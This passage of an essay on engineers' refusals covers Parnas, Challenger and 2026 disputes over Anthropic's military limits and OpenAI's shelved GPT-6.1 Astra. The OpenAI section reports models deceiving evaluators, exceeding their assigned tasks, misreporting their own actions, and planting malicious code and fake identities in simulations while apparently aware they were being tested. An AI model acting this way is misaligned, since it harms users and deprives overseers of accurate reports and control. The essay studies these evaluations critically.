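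An engineer should therefore decline if a failure could kill or ruin many people, if nobody can credibly limit its likelihood or its reach, and if it would cause harm before anyone could stop it. Informed consent or the lack of an alternative can outweigh these reasons, as when a dying patient accepts an untried treatment, but the patient has to know that it is untried. Most people can't tell whether a bridge or a program is safe, so their consent means little unless an engineer has told them what she knows. For a whole country, the nearest substitute for individual consent is a vote by representatives who have been told the truth.

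The tougher spring passes. *Challenger* doesn't meet all the conditions for refusing to build, since few people were at risk and the flight records gave some idea of the danger. But the engineers were right to refuse that particular launch, because a delay would have allowed a much safer one. SDI fails as a replacement for deterrence. It is harder to judge as an addition to deterrence, because if the defence had failed, Americans would have lost the money and faced whatever the Soviet Union had built in response, but would otherwise have been about as exposed as before.

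The nuclear missiles that SDI was supposed to make obsolete also do poorly on this test. Nobody has tried them in a full-scale war, and one mistake could kill millions of people who never agreed to the risk. Parnas was consistent and said he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country. Someone who thinks deterrence prevents a worse war will reply that there is no better alternative. Their disagreement with Parnas is about international politics, so an engineering test can't settle it.

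British regulators already place part of the burden on companies. Coeckelbergh (2006), in *Regulation or Responsibility?*, explains that offshore oil companies must argue in a written safety case that they have made their risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The phrase is vague, and the shipping industry struggled to work out how to show that a ship met this standard. But having to write the argument down is still useful. An engineer preparing a safety case for SDI, for example, would have had no realistic tests to cite.

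### If someone else will build it

An engineer who declines may be handing the work to someone else. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find a job. An older chemist can get him one in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should apparently accept, since his family will gain and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought this leaves out each person's special responsibility for what he himself does. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is, and he can't be expected to set it aside whenever refusing would lead to a worse outcome.

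In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", by which people sometimes mean that their own share of the harm is too small to matter. He imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. The same reasoning applies to a programmer who writes a thousandth of a dangerous system, and to anyone who uses the problem of many hands as an excuse.

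George's excuse is different, because somebody else would do *all* of his share if he refused. Glover took this excuse more seriously when it is true, but thought that people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as how a refusal influences others.

Suppose a project would do an expected amount of harm *H* with an average engineer in the job. A more careful engineer could reduce that harm by a fraction *r* if she took the job, while her refusal would have a probability *q* of stopping the project. The expected harm is (1 − *r*)*H* if she accepts and (1 − *q*)*H* if she refuses, so on outcomes alone she should accept when *r* is greater than *q*. For example, if she could halve the harm and her refusal had a 2 percent chance of stopping the project, she should accept.

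The comparison came out the other way for Parnas. He believed that no engineer could make the system trustworthy, so his *r* was close to zero, and his reputation gave him a better chance than most of influencing Congress. Staying might even have increased the danger, because his name would have made the promise easier to believe. For Lund, *q* was close to one on the night before the launch. Anyone using the model should remember that an engineer has a financial interest in believing she makes a project safer.

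People are also less replaceable when they refuse together. If only ten engineers could do a job, each could truthfully say that nine others would take it, but the project could not go ahead if all ten refused. In late 1985 an assistant professor at Berkeley asked his colleagues to sign a petition that called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise", according to *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. Thousands of scientists across the country pledged to refuse SDI money, and each pledge made replacements a little scarcer. A company has more power than any of its employees because it can hold a product back altogether, though a rival may still release one.

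An engineer can't answer Parnas's moral complaint by saying that someone else would do the work if she refused. If she doesn't believe a system will work, she isn't entitled to say it will just because a colleague would. If the colleague made the claim instead and believed it, nobody would be lying.

Parnas agreed with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons can sometimes leave the world to its worst enemies, and he did not rule out working on weapons again. He admitted that this seemed inconsistent. It is less inconsistent if he was objecting to weapons that can't do what their makers promise or can't spare the innocent.

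### What refusing costs

Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised to keep them. He also had a university post, and his CV lists a 1987 award for professional and social responsibility. Others lost more than he did. Richard Ruquist had been enthusiastic about missile defence before SDI existed, but came to think it a terrible mistake. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars*, Ruquist (1988) describes resigning from a major SDI contractor and giving up a good job. After McDonald and Boisjoly testified about *Challenger*, Thiokol demoted McDonald and relented only when members of Congress intervened. Boisjoly left the company after colleagues shunned him.

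Summers, a psychologist who studied how well-meaning computer professionals come to do harmful work, attributes this partly to everyday economic needs. Those needs excuse some things better than others. An engineer who refuses to sign a false assurance is only declining to do wrong herself, and a mortgage doesn't make signing acceptable, though it may reduce her blame. An engineer who goes public makes a sacrifice to prevent a wrong that other people are committing, and most of us think the duty to do that is weaker. We might excuse George for taking the job at the weapons laboratory, but it would be much harder to excuse him for certifying that a leaking store of nerve gas was safe.

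The size of the danger also matters. By the statisticians' estimates, launching at 31°F instead of 60°F raised the chance of losing the crew by about 11 percentage points. With seven people aboard, that meant nearly 0.8 additional expected deaths, and keeping one's job is a poor justification for a risk that large.

Employers create much of the risk that engineers take by refusing, and could remove it. Under the software engineering code, managers must not punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Coeckelbergh points out that political, economic or bureaucratic structures may keep engineers from acting on a problem they see. He doesn't think that managers' large part in a decision relieves engineers of responsibility for it. Lund was still at fault for giving in to Mason, who was also at fault for making him choose between his judgement as an engineer and his place among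 the managers.

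## AI withheld as unreliable: autonomous weapons and a shelved model in 2026

Thiokol's engineers could object to launching *Challenger*, but their employer could overrule them. In 2026 two AI companies withheld their own systems. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government responded by excluding the company from defence work. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had done badly in safety tests.

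### Why Anthropic set two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic let the military use it for work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

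In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, "may prove critical for our national defense". His main objection was that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He added that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist yet, and said he had offered to help the department make the technology more reliable.

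He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The danger here is largely that the system would work. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Anthropic mixed these reasons elsewhere. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which would be a malfunction. In a January essay, he discussed autonomous weapons alongside surveillance as a route to "AI-enabled totalitarianism". More accurate weapons would not ease the fear that a government will turn obedient weapons on its own people. Still, the weapons limit seems to rest mainly on unreliability, because Amodei's February statement describes conditions under which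 he might lift it.

That statement gives no failure rate. Amodei told the department that his view came from Anthropic's training and testing of Claude, but the public could not check that evidence. Parnas, by contrast, had published an argument about missile defence that other engineers could check. Still, the burden of proof favours Anthropic. By the arithmetic used for the Therac-25, showing with 95 percent confidence that a weapon picks a wrong target at most once in 10,000 attacks would take about 30,000 realistic trials without a mistake. Under the professional codes, an engineer without such evidence should withhold approval.

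An obvious alternative was to have a person approve each attack. Suppose a model picks the wrong target once in 200 attacks. Over 10,000 attacks it would make 50 mistakes, and a reviewer who catches nine in ten would reduce them to five. A hurried reviewer who catches one in ten would leave 45, so human review helps much only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree.

### The government's reasons

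On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

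Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

The government objected partly on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's executives. It also had practical concerns. Michael wrote in a memo that the company might disable or alter Claude during a battle. He said that in December Anthropic had suggested officers call the company for permission to go beyond a limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links the episode to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's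 president in January.

The practical argument is about reliability, because software that declines an officer's order in combat has failed, whether the cause is a bug or a principle. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two judges at a May hearing suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the supplier, might justify the supply-risk designation. But unpredictability doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its rivals, since the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

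NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has also said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have had little effect on it in the short run, and the argument was mostly about who had the right to set them.

Thayer (2026) defends the government's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable argument for buying from someone else, but it doesn't explain why the government needed to go further, since Amodei had accepted that the department might change suppliers and had offered to help it do so.

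### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws that define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
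| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. The government's behaviour also cast doubt on its fears. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin added that the department could still choose another supplier.

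Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government's main example in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which Lin noted had been using the ordinary commercial version. The majority replied to the point about remote access that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using an old one forever.

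The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry group, quotes the opinion as saying that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". This resembles strict liability, since a supplier can lose business without being at fault. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive and subversive acts. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

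A buyer may reasonably care only about whether a product meets its needs. But a designer who openly states a product's limits is fulfilling an ethical duty of engineers. If the government can treat her like a saboteur for doing so, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts.

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different definitions. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive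 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to handle harder tasks with less human help. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the new model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

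Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, identifies two evaluations in which the shelved model did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its own actions truthfully. Each fault makes the other more dangerous. If a model oversteps in 1 percent of tasks and conceals a quarter of those cases, there are 2,500 hidden oversteps per million tasks. If both rates double, the number rises to 10,000.

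It is sensible to stop a release because the model did worse than its predecessor, but a model could do better and still be unsafe. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had created fake identities and planted malicious code in simulated software projects. It attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. Jackson (2026) describes these results in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* and says that OpenAI would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, noted the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #195* (November 2026). The delay will have served its purpose if that model does better on the two evaluations.

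### Refusing a use, delaying a release, refusing to build

| | What the maker withholds | Who could defeat the decision | What might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on autonomous weapons | One use of a product it sells | A customer who breaks the contract | More reliable models and proper oversight |
| OpenAI on GPT-6.1 Astra | A product, from all its customers | A rival with a similar model | Better test results |
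| Parnas on missile defence | His own work | Another engineer | Some way to establish that the software works |

A customer still has the product after its maker forbids a particular use. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or technically enforce its terms, so the ban depended on the department keeping its word. A contractual limit can show that the maker didn't approve a use, even if it doesn't prevent that use.

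Delaying a release gives the maker more control, but the model still exists, and an agent that exceeds its instructions could do harm from a research laboratory before any customer has used it. Jain said that development had to be safe "in the company" as well as for users, and Jackson accuses OpenAI of repeatedly failing to secure its models internally.

Neither company ruled out further development. Anthropic offered to help make AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and OpenAI continued developing GPT-6. Anthropic's offer makes sense if the only objection to such weapons is that they are unreliable, but someone who thinks machines should never decide whom to kill would object to the offer as well as to the Pentagon's demand.

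### Who may decide that the risk is too great?

Suppose a warship's defense system can fire on small drone boats without waiting for an officer's approval, and this prevents 20 additional hits over 2,000 attacks. If the system mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker once every 2,000 attacks, it destroys one fishing boat over the same period. If it does so once every 20 attacks, it destroys 100.

The maker is well placed to estimate the error rate, but it can't say how likely an attack is, how much damage a hit would do, or how much danger to civilians is acceptable in a war. A government should decide those questions because it has the intelligence and is accountable to voters and courts. Amodei conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

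The maker's advantage in knowledge is also limited, because the department and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before using it, so officials can look for failures themselves. But the maker has seen how the model behaves in training and elsewhere, and should tell the government what it has found. If the maker knew that the higher error rate was correct, a decision based on the lower one would be badly wrong.

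A government's right to choose the purpose doesn't oblige every supplier to help. "Lawful" is also a weaker standard than "safe", because legislators may not have considered a new technology, and foreign civilians in the line of fire have no vote. An engineer who thinks a weapon will kill the wrong people can accept that elected leaders decide whether to fight and still refuse to build it.

Jackson has the opposite worry about OpenAI. He approves of its decision on GPT-6.1 but thinks it "negligent and naive" to let any private company judge whether its own models are safe to release. Companies lose customers when they wait, and a rival may be less careful. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether companies may release them.

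His proposal is compatible with Anthropic's right to refuse. A dangerous system could need approval from both a maker with good reason to believe it fit for the use and a public authority that accepts the remaining risk, so either could stop it. But a single supplier might then withhold something a country urgently needs. A legal order to supply it, if the legislature has authorised one, would be more honest than pressing the maker to agree, because the government would take responsibility for overruling the warning and the maker wouldn't have to pretend to have changed its mind.

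### Supplying a product after calling it unfit

Suppose Anthropic had given in on February 27, and the military had later put Claude in control of a weapon that killed civilians by mistake. Amodei's February 26 statement would be strong evidence that the company had noticed the risk. If taking that risk was also grossly unjustified, the company would have been reckless, not just negligent.

Like Ford's paperwork on the Pinto, the statement would be evidence of what the company knew, not a further fault. A rival that had the same test results and said nothing would be equally reckless, though its recklessness would be harder to detect.

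Anthropic could have had good reasons to change its mind, such as a better model, new trials or a rule that an officer must approve each attack, but the threat of losing a contract is not a good reason. A supplier that withdrew a warning under commercial pressure alone would be in much the same position as Robert Lund when he approved the *Challenger* launch.

Signing for "all lawful uses" would also have been different from delivering software for a particular autonomous weapon. The Pentagon said it had no plan to use the software in such weapons, so Anthropic would have been accepting a risk that it would. Anthropic would have had to weigh the Pentagon's assurance against its refusal to put that assurance in the contract.

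A supplier that tells the government about a weapon's faults is less to blame for deception, and the disclosure may lead to better precautions. American civil law also gives some weight to the government's informed choice. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. But a general who knows the risks can't consent to them on behalf of a family in a misidentified car, so disclosure doesn't settle whether the supplier should have provided the weapon at all.

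The same reasoning applies to GPT-6.1. If OpenAI had released the model in October despite the test results, it could not have claimed to be unaware of the danger. It would have needed to show that the benefits justified the risk or that a new safeguard had reduced it.

### What the refusals changed

The Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's limits. Federal agencies began removing Claude, and Anthropic put at risk an agreement worth up to $200 million. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater", though OpenAI had just gained from his company's loss.

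Some people at rival companies made Anthropic a little harder to replace. More than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on the military's use of their company's models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). OpenAI and Google employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The government's ban was incomplete, and by April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

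The refusal may not have prevented an autonomous weapon, since the Pentagon denied planning to use Claude in one and could ask another supplier, but it kept Anthropic from approving a use it believed was unsafe. OpenAI could achieve more by itself, because customers can't use a model it hasn't released. It cancelled GPT-6.1 just before its annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, but OpenAI kept the model from the public and had a successor on the market in November.
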